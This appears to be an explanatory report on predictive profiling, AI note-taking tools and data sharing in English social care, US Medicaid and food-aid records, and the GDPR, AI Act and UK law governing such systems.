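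### The 2020 trials of predictive models

What Works for Children's Social Care, an organisation that promoted evidence-based practice in England, spent 18 months testing predictive models with four councils. Each model predicted whether a case would escalate after a point at which a social worker had to make a decision, such as whether to close it. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* says the researchers tried to predict eight outcomes and built four versions of the model for each, which would make 32 models, but Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) count 24 in *Machine learning in children’s services*.

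On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. The researchers had decided in advance that a model would succeed if its average precision exceeded 0.65, but no model reached that level. Average precision summarises how often a model's flags are right across all possible thresholds. For real use, the researchers would have wanted a score higher than 0.65. Adding the text of social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse.

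For seven of the eight outcomes, the base rate was between 2% and 7%. If it were 5% in a set of 1,000 cases, 50 children would be at risk. A model with the average error rates would flag 25 children, 15 of them wrongly, and miss 40 of the 50 at risk. The chance that a child is at risk would rise from 5% to 40% with a flag, but fall only to 4.1% without one (40 of 975 children). The researchers feared that social workers would nevertheless take the lack of a flag as reassurance and drop a well-founded concern.

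Private suppliers replied that their own systems draw on more kinds of data. Barking and Dagenham had tested OneView on past records, and reported that 88% of the alerts it would have raised concerned children who did go into care. This figure leaves out children who went into care without an alert, so a system that flagged only the most obvious cases could score just as high while missing most of the children who go into care. The council also quoted an accuracy of 80% to 85% in another London borough, but the Ada Lovelace Institute could not tell who had measured it.

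Hackney, another London borough, dropped its Xantura system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". Michael Sanders, who led What Works, said that anyone who believed such models worked should now publish their results. Of 129 social workers polled for the study, 34% thought nobody should use predictive models at all, and only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families for early help.

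The trials did not rule out that prediction can work. The test in Larimer County, Colorado, had better results, but it measured a different outcome, whether children were safer when teams saw a score. These studies contain no comparable evidence for any English council's system. The English models also tried to predict escalation, which is partly the council's own decision.

### Parents who stay away

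Profiling can also change which families come forward.

*Red flags!* combines a representative UK survey of 843 parents, nine focus groups with 36 parents, and interviews with 23 parents who had used family services. Only 14% of those surveyed thought agencies should join records without consent, and 39% accepted councils contracting the work out to companies. Just over half knew that agencies could join records from different sources.

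Five of the mothers interviewed had avoided a service because they thought it would link, share and misread their information. Two avoided going to hospital, one took her child out of school to teach at home, and another went without mental-health support. Such fears had some basis, as one parent had faced a child-protection investigation over missed medical appointments that the hospital had cancelled. Five parents had asked to see their files, and none received the full record.

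These interviews can't show how many parents avoid services. The researchers recruited through adverts, social media and word of mouth, and half of the parents they interviewed had been the subject of a child-protection referral, so people with bad experiences were probably over-represented. Fear of linked data is also hard to separate from fear of social workers, since a worried doctor can refer a family by phone without any database. In the survey, fewer than 35% felt confident they would not avoid a service that joined up information about their family. The rest include people who were unsure, and when a child is ill, parents may not act as they expected.

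The findings suggest that some parents may stay away if councils explain their systems openly. But if councils say nothing, parents are left to learn about the systems from online forums, where, one interviewee said, parents warn each other not to ask for help.

### From a visit to a case note

The quality of linked records depends on what social workers write down, and software now drafts some of it. By February 2026, 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research reported by CARE (2026).

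*Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's public record of an AI note-taking tool, describes how adult social workers use it. The social worker asks for verbal consent and records the conversation on a council device. The recording goes to a UK cloud service run by the supplier, Beam, where one AI model transcribes it and a language model from OpenAI writes a summary. The social worker checks and corrects the draft, then pastes it into the council's case-management system. This becomes the official case note, which later workers may use to plan the person's care.

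Anyone can object to being recorded. The worker then uses pen and paper, and the person's care is unaffected. Families had less of a real choice about linked records, but someone hoping for more care may still not feel free to object. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees mentioned children who disliked being recorded after bad experiences of police interviews, and said they would not use the tools with people who had paranoia.

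The time that AI note-takers save varies widely. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute described 39 interviews in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, reported savings of up to nine hours a week in its pilot. It planned to repeat an earlier study of staff time after a year of using the tool, which should give a firmer figure.

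Some people checked the draft in two minutes. Others went through it line by line and saved no time, so some of the largest savings may come from people who check the least. Managers disagreed about how to use the saved time. The director in Dumfries and Galloway wanted better relationships with families, while a manager elsewhere wanted to see whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one.

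### Invented and softened details

One social worker found that an AI draft mentioned suicidal thoughts the client had never talked about. The social worker caught the error, but other errors have reached the files. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a worker who had seen wrong names, and talk about somebody's cat, in a child's record. Nobody knows how common such errors are, because councils have mostly measured time saved. The interviewees were confident that they caught the errors in their own drafts but worried about errors in their colleagues' drafts, which suggests that some of them were too confident.

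Beam reports that its transcription is 98% accurate. If that means 98% of words are right, an hour's conversation at 150 words a minute would contain about 180 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence. The figure covers only the transcript, and a summary can leave out or invent things even when the transcript is perfect.

Suppose a social worker misses an invented line about suicidal thoughts in a mother's case note. Six months later, a colleague reads the note before a first visit and asks for a mental-health assessment. The referral repeats the claim, which looks better supported because it now appears in two documents. If the council also has software like OneView, which searches notes for risk factors, the line could contribute to an alert. By then, nobody can check the note against the recording, because Beam deletes its recordings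 within 120 days. Early deletion protects the mother's privacy but also removes the best evidence that the note is wrong.

A summary can also do harm by understating a person's needs. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this with real care records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a copy of each record with only the person's gender changed and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "unable" more often for men. One summary described an 84-year-old man as having poor mobility and no care package, while the summary of the same record with the gender changed described a woman as independent despite her limitations. If a council rations care by need, she could get less of it. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women, so a council could reduce the problem by testing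 models before choosing one. The results don't show how the newer models in commercial note-takers behave.

In a more serious case of softening, a child-protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court. The child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys. The state's information commissioner, who reported on the case in 2024, found that the mistake had not changed its outcome. The worker had also entered personal details about the family into ChatGPT, disclosing them to a company outside the department's control. The commissioner ordered the department to block such tools. An approved note-taker with a proper contract deals with the disclosure problem, but a worker can still overlook a misleading sentence in its draft.

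Language models may also miss the most important information in a file. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used them to track families' progress in case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could identify signs of progress towards a family's agreed goals, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the ones workers most wanted help with.

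The public seems willing to accept AI note-takers if a person checks the result. In an experiment by Jed Meers and colleagues, described in the CELCIS webinar, carers in England read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used a checked AI summary, or used an AI summary with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply when no check was mentioned. The checked summary scored better than handwritten notes on transparency, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers were judging an imagined assessment, and few could have known how brief a real check may be.

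### Why councils buy, and what suppliers control

Councils had good reasons to look for help. Barking and Dagenham's chief executive says local government's core spending power has fallen by 27% in real terms since 2010, while demand has grown. Reviews of children's deaths often find that agencies failed to share information. Residents were also tired of repeating their story to each department. Dumfries and Galloway found that its children's social workers spent a third of their time on administration and worked nine unpaid hours a week. The director first considered hiring more administrators, but could have paid for them only by cutting frontline staff.

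The financial case for OneView was weaker. The contract was worth £1.025 million over an initial four years, and in December 2019 the council expected it to save £1.132 million in children's services by the end of the third year. Only £55,000 of that was staff time. About £777,000, or 69%, was to come from helping families before their problems got worse, which depended on finding the right families. The council paused the alerts in children's services in January 2020. It had set no measurable target for improving families' lives, so it had no good way to tell whether the money was well spent.

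The algorithm was Xantura's intellectual property, although the council's staff questioned the company about its models, helped to develop some of them and suggested conditions for alerts, such as a minimum level of council-tax debt. A social worker who doubted an alert could see only the risk factors the system displayed. The Ada Lovelace Institute could not obtain details of how the software matched records. In October 2023, three years after the interviews, Xantura withdrew its employees' consent to take part in the institute's study, and the institute removed their quotations and information about the risk factors. The institute recommends that councils secure a contractual right to examine the model and its training data.

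Newcastle's agreement with Beam gives the council more protection in some respects. It lasts 12 months and covers up to 6,000 hours of recordings. Beam may not use the data to train models, and the finished notes stay in the council's system. But the service also relies on OpenAI, Amazon, Google and several other companies, and the council does not control when they change their models. Summaries could therefore become less reliable without any change to the contract. Newcastle has assessed the privacy risks but has not published the assessment.

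Its public record gives no price for leaving. The notes would be easy to keep, so the council would mainly lose the staff time the tool had been saving. That loss would matter more if managers had already filled the time with extra visits. Leaving a system like OneView is harder, because a council would have to match its records again with different software. Councils do leave, however. Many bought software to score the fraud risk of people claiming housing benefit or council-tax support, and Kelly reports that 30 of them dropped it within four years, mostly because it did not meet expectations.

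Bristol built its own system to avoid these problems. A data scientist there wanted "complete control over everything" and said nobody could explain another company's black box. The city could set its own weights and rebuild the model when its accuracy fell. But it still scored families without asking them, and it did not find out whether the scores helped. Bristol's staff could answer questions about the model because the city owned the code, but families had to know the model existed before they could ask.

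## United States benefit records: immigration enforcement and contractor breaches

Some English parents avoid services because they fear that staff will share what they say. Since 2025, the US federal government has given immigration officers data from Medicaid, a public health insurance program, and has demanded states' food aid records. A court can review officials' decision to reuse these records and order them to stop. A court order is little help against thieves, who have also taken records from Conduent, a company that handles benefits work for many states.

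### From a hospital bill to an immigration officer

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, holds records on about 77 million people, which it receives from states. It used to promise applicants that it would use their information only to run its health programmes. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, quotes a further promise not to use "any immigration status you share with us" for immigration enforcement. From at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had its own policy of not using such data.

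Undocumented immigrants cannot enrol in full Medicaid, but they still appear in its records because hospitals must treat emergencies and Medicaid pays for patients who would qualify for coverage if not for their immigration status. Someone who arrives by ambulance after a car crash is in no position to consider who might later see the bill.

In June 2025 CMS passed data on enrollees in several states to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. A July agreement gave selected ICE staff direct access to the national Medicaid database. KFF lists the fields as name, address, phone number, date of birth, sex, race, ethnicity, locality, and Medicaid and Social Security numbers. The agreement also mentioned bank details, email addresses and internet addresses, and did not limit ICE to the records of noncitizens.

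### What the court allowed

Twenty states, led by California, sued in July 2025, and two more joined later. They argued that the transfer broke federal privacy law and that the agencies had ignored how much patients, hospitals and states relied on the earlier promises. In August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the transfer for the states that had sued. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found nothing "categorically unlawful" about immigration officers getting data from a health agency, but faulted the agencies for dropping a long-standing policy without weighing the consequences. The judge also doubted that CMS could have kept its policy if Homeland Security objected, so CMS may have promised patients more privacy than it could guarantee.

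The agencies then gave written reasons. ICE considered the interests of unlawfully present people who had relied on the promise, but gave them "little to no weight". In a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 29 December, Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted most of their reasoning, because courts give agencies wide discretion on such questions. A federal statute requires any agency to give Homeland Security, on request, information in its records about the identity and location of "aliens". The states cited the Privacy Act and HIPAA's health-privacy rules, but both allow disclosures for law enforcement.

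The order let CMS share citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, but only for people living in the country unlawfully. It barred sharing any other data, including medical details. If CMS could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could share neither. These limits protect data from the 22 states in the lawsuit. For data from other states, the agencies could follow their own broader terms.

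### Emergency care as a proxy for unlawful presence

The order assumed that CMS could identify people who were in the country unlawfully, but according to KFF, the version of the database available to researchers has no field for this. The closest is a code for people "eligible only for payment of emergency Medicaid services". It covers undocumented immigrants, but also some lawful residents, such as green-card holders in the five-year wait that many face before they can enrol.

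The code is only a proxy when it is used to find people to deport, and its error rate depends on how many lawfully present people also have it. If 1,000 people have the code and 300 of them are lawfully present, a list made from it has a false discovery rate of 30%. In October 2026 a new law began to restrict Medicaid for refugees, people granted asylum and some other lawful immigrants, which moves more of them into the emergency-only group. If 200 of them joined the 1,000, the rate would rise to 500 in 1,200, or about 42%, without any change in the method. CMS may hold better data than researchers see. If it doesn't, a strict reading of the December order would have let it share almost nothing based on this code.

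In *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, Joffe-Block (2026) describes a file that CMS sent on 7 January 2026 with data on millions of people, including people in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. On 30 April the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement. In late May, after officials admitted sharing too much data, Judge Chhabria paused the transfers.

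In July the government disclosed that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the January file again while trying to share data from other states. ICE deleted the second copy, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official said it was technically difficult to promise that no copies remained. ICE had also sent the data to Palantir, a data-analytics company, through a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the file.

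Palantir runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the app draws on Medicaid data, maps potential targets and gives each address a "confidence score". An address that someone gave to receive an insurance card can therefore help an officer decide which home to visit. If the family has moved, the officer may find another household there.

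A narrower design would avoid some of these mistakes. ICE could send CMS the names of people it already had grounds to deport, and CMS could return only their addresses. Linking records by name and date of birth would still produce false matches, but CMS would not need to guess anyone's immigration status or send a file on millions of patients.

The government asked for data on potentially all immigrants without permanent status. On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's). He was sceptical about including people with temporary protection from deportation, such as those who arrived as children and can stay under the DACA programme. He told the two sides to agree on wording that would protect people who were lawfully in the country, even temporarily.

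### Checking eligibility or finding people

Health officials first defended the sharing as a matter of programme integrity. The federal government said it had shared the data to keep Medicaid for those "lawfully entitled" to it, a statement that *Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump Administration*, from the California Attorney General's Office, quotes and disputes. The aim is legitimate, and states accept federal audits. But Congress extended emergency Medicaid to people regardless of immigration status, so an undocumented patient's enrolment in the emergency-only group is not evidence of fraud.

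The direction of the data transfer also counts against this explanation. To check whether someone qualifies, a health agency needs to get the person's immigration status from Homeland Security, but it doesn't need to tell ICE where the person lives. The stated purpose of the July agreement was for ICE to use the data to get "identity and location information", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. By December the government was defending the policy in court mainly as immigration enforcement, for which it had a much better legal case.

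California replied that people enrolled on the understanding that the state would use their data only to run the programme. That objection is strongest for those who enrolled before the change, because they can't take back an address they have already given. New applicants could be warned, but someone who needs dialysis may have to enrol anyway.

### The demand for food-aid records

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. States run it and keep the applications, while the Agriculture Department pays for the benefits. In 2025 the department told states to hand over applicants' and recipients' names, dates of birth, addresses, Social Security numbers and records of benefits received, going back to January 2020. It relied on its powers to inspect states' records and on a March 2025 executive order against "information silos", which tells agencies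 to share more data with one another. CMS's notice about Medicaid also draws on that order, according to NepYork's *HHS Announces Intent to Resume Sharing Certain Medicaid Information with ICE*.

The programme-integrity argument is stronger for food aid than for Medicaid. A man who claims food aid in both Ohio and Kentucky looks like an ordinary recipient in each state's files, so finding him requires comparing records across states. But the department could search for duplicates using coded identifiers and request names only where two codes matched. Each match would also need checking before anyone lost benefits, since the man may have moved between the states mid-month.

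A group of mostly Democratic-led states sued in California, arguing that SNAP law allows them to disclose applicants' information only for limited purposes. They feared that the department would pass the information on for immigration enforcement. In October 2025 a federal judge found that the states were likely to win and temporarily barred the department from cutting their funding for refusing to share the records. The federal government separately sued Michigan for its records. In October 2026 a judge there paused that case so that the California court could decide the shared "core legal issue" first, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*. A state that complied before a final ruling could face the same problem as the states in the Medicaid case, because winning later would not remove copies from federal computers.

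### Health information from shelters

President Trump's July 2025 executive order on homelessness, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, could extend this kind of reuse to shelters. It provides for organisations that receive federal homelessness funding to collect health-related information from the people they help, share it with police where the law permits, and use it to connect people with medical care.

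The phrase "where the law permits" means that the order does not by itself override existing privacy rules. The order also does not directly bind shelters. The housing department would have to put the requirement into regulations or grant conditions, and it is unclear whether it has done so. If it did, people would have a new reason to hide drug use or a past suicide attempt at intake, even though disclosing them can move people up the queue for housing.

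### The Conduent breach

Conduent prints letters, processes documents and makes payments for public agencies and private insurers. It supports about 100 million US residents across government health programmes, most of whom have probably never heard of it. According to *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action* (Coker, 2026), intruders got into its systems in October 2024 and the company did not notice for almost three months. SafePay, a gang that steals data and demands money, said it had taken 8.5 terabytes.

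The breach affected about 62 million people, not all of them on benefits. The stolen files may have included their names, home addresses, birth dates, Social Security numbers, and medical and health-insurance details. Conduent began writing to the people affected in October 2025, about nine months after it found the intrusion and a year after the thieves got in. During that year, someone could have had a loan taken out in their name without knowing where the thief got their details.

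In October 2026 Conduent agreed to pay $80 million to settle a class action, without admitting fault. That is about $1.29 per person affected, before legal fees. The money would also pay for credit monitoring and monitoring for misuse of medical data. Coker reports that people can claim cash only for documented losses from fraud or identity theft, up to $3,500 each. Even if all the money went to claims of that size, it would cover fewer than 23,000 people, or about one in 2,700. Losses are also hard to prove, because people whose Social Security numbers have leaked more than once can rarely show which leak a fraudster used.

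About 40 million of the 62 million people had their data in complex backup files that outsiders could not easily read, so their risk may be lower. The other 22 million had theirs in files that were easy to access. The settlement was not yet final. *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* (Levine, 2026) reports that on 22 October the judge asked for more information by 5 November, and that there was still no claim form. Conduent agreed to strengthen its protections. But it told investors that it had cyber insurance and did not expect the deal to have a material effect on its finances, which suggests that the cost of the settlement alone gives it little reason to spend more on security.

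The disputed transfer of records to ICE can lead to detention, and it mainly endangers immigrants and the people they live with, because ICE is looking for particular people. The thieves in the Conduent breach could sell anyone's details, most likely leading to fraud. The states suing over Medicaid data have asked for court orders, which could restrict how ICE uses addresses but wouldn't compensate patients. The Conduent settlement offers money, though it can't restrict what the thieves do with the data. Sharing records also increases the risk of theft, because each agency or contractor that receives a copy is another place it can be stolen from.

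### Whether people stayed away

Sharing Medicaid data with ICE also harms people whose data is never shared if fear of ICE makes them leave the program. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 51% of immigrant adults were somewhat or very concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. A smaller share, 14%, said that they or a relative had avoided seeking medical care since January 2025 because of immigration worries. Among those who were probably undocumented, the share was 48%.

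Respondents gave those answers after news of the first transfer but before CMS formally announced its policy in November 2025. The answers also covered every kind of immigration worry, including the risk of arrest at a hospital, so they can't show how much avoidance came from data sharing.

State Medicaid officials and health-care providers told Chhabria's court that people were leaving the programme, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. They see enrolment and missed appointments directly, but they were supporting one side, and the states filed their motion only about a month after the June transfer. Chhabria still found the evidence of harm strong enough to block the sharing. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that in September 2026 a New York judge refused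 to block a federal plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm to recipients.

Enrolment counts would be better evidence than survey answers, but they are hard to interpret. Undocumented people are not enrolled in full Medicaid, so if they avoided care, the sign would be fewer emergency claims, which could also mean that fewer undocumented people live in the state. Among lawful immigrants, any fall in enrolment after October 2026 will partly reflect the new limits on who qualifies. The most useful group to study may be citizen children with immigrant parents, because their own status gives them no reason to leave the programme. If their enrolment fell after June 2025 by more than that of other children in equally poor families, fear would be a likely cause. Even then, it would be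 hard to separate fear of a shared database from fear of arrest on the way to the clinic.

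## What data-protection and AI law require of profiling in social services

The dispute over Medicaid records depended largely on how much discretion American courts give agencies. European agencies have less freedom because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to handle personal data without a legal ground. The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Parts of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2025.

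Suppose a city in the EU pays rent allowances to 20,000 households and wants a model to choose which of them to check for wrong payments. The city needs a legal ground before it scores anyone.

### Why consent is rarely the answer

The GDPR lists six lawful bases for processing personal data. Consent is the best known, but it rarely suits a public authority, because people who depend on a service can seldom refuse freely. They could also withdraw consent at any time, and those hiding a second income would have good reason to withdraw it.

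Authorities usually rely on their public task instead, which covers processing they need for a task that the law gives them. That law must serve the public interest and be proportionate to its aim. A recipient can object to the processing, and the authority must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Businesses often rely on their "legitimate interests", a looser basis that authorities cannot use for their official tasks.

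### Limits on reusing data, and the SyRI judgment

Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the people concerned. A large exception allows a proportionate law to authorise incompatible reuse for aims such as preventing crime. The city could probably check rent allowances against its own payment records, but would need clear legal authority to add school attendance data.

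Data minimisation requires the city to use only the data it needs. This is awkward for machine learning, because developers often have to try inputs to find out which ones help. They can still test removing inputs one at a time and drop those that add little accuracy.

In 2020 the district court in The Hague applied these principles to SyRI, the Dutch national system for detecting welfare fraud. Local authorities and other agencies could ask the government to link their records on an area's residents, compare them with a secret risk model and report the people who seemed worth investigating. The law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, debt, education and housing.

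The court accepted that the government could use new technology to fight fraud. But, as the Council of Europe notes, it found that SyRI and its legislation did not meet the necessity and proportionality requirements of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges could think of hardly any personal data that the law excluded from SyRI. Because the state refused to disclose the risk model, they could not check whether it was sound or whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a serious concern because SyRI was used only in poorer districts. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had reported them.

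The judgment does not rule out narrower and more open systems. The court rejected the law behind SyRI because it lacked safeguards, and did not find that SyRI had misjudged any particular person.

### Health, ethnic origin and their proxies

Special category data include data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation that processes them needs a justification in addition to its lawful basis. For social services, the justification usually comes from social-protection law, the provision of care, or a substantial public interest set out in legislation.

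Nationality, language and poverty are not on the list of special category data, although they can act as proxies for characteristics that are. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests. It held that publishing a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the name deserved the same protection as special category data. By that reasoning, a field for spoken language could also qualify if it reveals ethnic origin. It is less clear whether the rule covers patterns that software finds without anyone looking for them.

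The restriction can also hinder fairness tests, because the city can't find out whether its model wrongly flags disabled people more often unless it knows who is disabled. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, which previously allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI, where it is strictly necessary. One example it gives is a risk-scoring tool for public permits.

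### Assessing the risks in advance

The city must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it starts, because it plans to profile people systematically and base significant decisions on the results. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the city will reduce them. The city should also ask the people affected for their views, but only "where appropriate", which makes this step easy to skip. If the remaining risk is high, the city must consult the data-protection regulator.

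The GDPR does not require the city to publish the assessment. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) at first refused to release any of its assessment for the machine-learning models it uses on benefit claims, according to Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*. It released a heavily redacted copy after the Information Commissioner intervened, and revealed more during a tribunal hearing. The department says disclosure could undermine its models. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact threshold for a flag, since a fraudster could use it to stay just below, but not to withhold error rates for disabled people or foreign nationals, which would not help anyone cheat.

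### Access, correction and explanation

People can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. If a recipient could prove that her brother moved out in March, the city would have to amend its records. The score is harder to correct because it is a prediction. She can show that it was calculated from incorrect data, but she can't prove that it should be 0.3 instead of 0.7.

Where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, the person profiled is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun and Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of Dun and Bradstreet's automated assessment. The Court held that Dun and Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of the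 customer's data it had used and how they had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be adequate to show how different data would have changed the outcome.

For the rent allowance, that could mean telling the recipient that the model would not have flagged her if she had lived at one address instead of four in the past two years. She could then check the addresses, or object that moving often is no sign of dishonesty.

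Dun and Bradstreet had also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A vendor therefore cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its algorithm intellectual property. National law can still restrict access where disclosure would obstruct an investigation, which gives fraud units an argument for refusal that a phone company would not have.

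### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where they are necessary for a contract with that person, or where a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. The article would clearly apply if a computer ended someone's rent allowance, but its application is less clear when staff act on a score produced by a computer.

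SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of their score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated it and SCHUFA would not have to tell them. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it.

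The ruling concerned a separate company and a private contract, so an agency that runs its own model could argue that it does not settle the matter. But the reasoning applies easily to such an agency, because a caseworker who receives a flag from a vendor or a data team often cannot explain it either. The Court did not set a percentage, but city staff who open a check on 97 of every 100 households that the model suggests are drawing strongly on the score, while they probably are not if they read the files and reject half of the suggestions.

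### The AI Act: what is banned and what is postponed

The GDPR regulates how organisations use personal data, while the AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. The AI Act bans social scoring, in which a system rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.

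Amnesty International argued in 2024 that the fraud-detection system of UDK, Denmark's benefits authority, worked as a social scoring system. UDK rejected this, according to Scottish Legal News' *New report finds mass surveillance and discrimination in automated welfare state*. European Commission guidelines published in February 2025 partly address the question. Under these, a benefit-fraud model is banned if it relies on facts with no apparent bearing on fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media, but it may use relevant, lawfully collected data. The guidelines suggest that a model based on household and payment records would be legal, though they don't bind courts.

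The Act's next category below banned systems is high-risk systems, which include AI that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI used to decide who gets housing assistance would normally count. A model that only selects claims for checking is a less certain case, because it does not revoke anything, but its purpose is to find payments to reduce or reclaim. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile people.

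Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Agencies must assign trained staff to oversee them, tell people when a system is used in decisions about them, and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

These duties do not apply yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives the current dates.

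| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, including impact assessments and Article 22 | May 2018 |
| AI Act's ban on certain social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties for systems deciding access to benefits and services | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. It is reasonable not to punish developers for failing to meet standards that don't exist yet. But the postponement also delays by 16 months an agency's duty to tell people that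 it is scoring them, which requires no technical standard. For systems already in use, the Act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The AI Act does not bind British departments, and the SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet rulings do not bind British courts, though the courts may take them into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has moved UK law further from the EU's, with its main data-protection changes taking effect in February 2026.

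The biggest change, to Article 22, lets organisations in the UK make significant decisions entirely by automated means on almost any lawful basis, as long as they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use special category data. A council could therefore automate a decision about a rent rebate without the specific legal authority it once needed, but would find this much harder if the software used health records.

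The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This helps claimants because a department cannot rely on a signature alone. However, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could lower the standard.

The Act also makes it easier to reuse personal data, by listing purposes that organisations may treat as compatible with the original one, including safeguarding vulnerable people and detecting crime. It confirms that people who ask for their data are entitled only to what a "reasonable and proportionate" search will find. If a parent's records are spread across several council departments, how much they receive may depend on how thorough a search the council thinks it has to make.

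### The Universal Credit test

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Since 2022 DWP has rapidly expanded its Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing claims. A selected claim may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* reports that DWP expected about 30% of the claims it reviewed to be incorrect. If so, most people reviewed have a correct claim. The reviews use special category data.

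In November 2026 it emerged that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was running a live test of an AI model to help staff choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of the figures the MP asked for.

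The two statements are consistent, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, and if a member of staff picks the claim, the model has not referred it directly. But the same reply lists Targeted Case Reviews among the department's activities to tackle fraud, and *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) calls them a fraud and error reduction programme. A reader of the October reply would not have realised that a model might help decide who faces a review.

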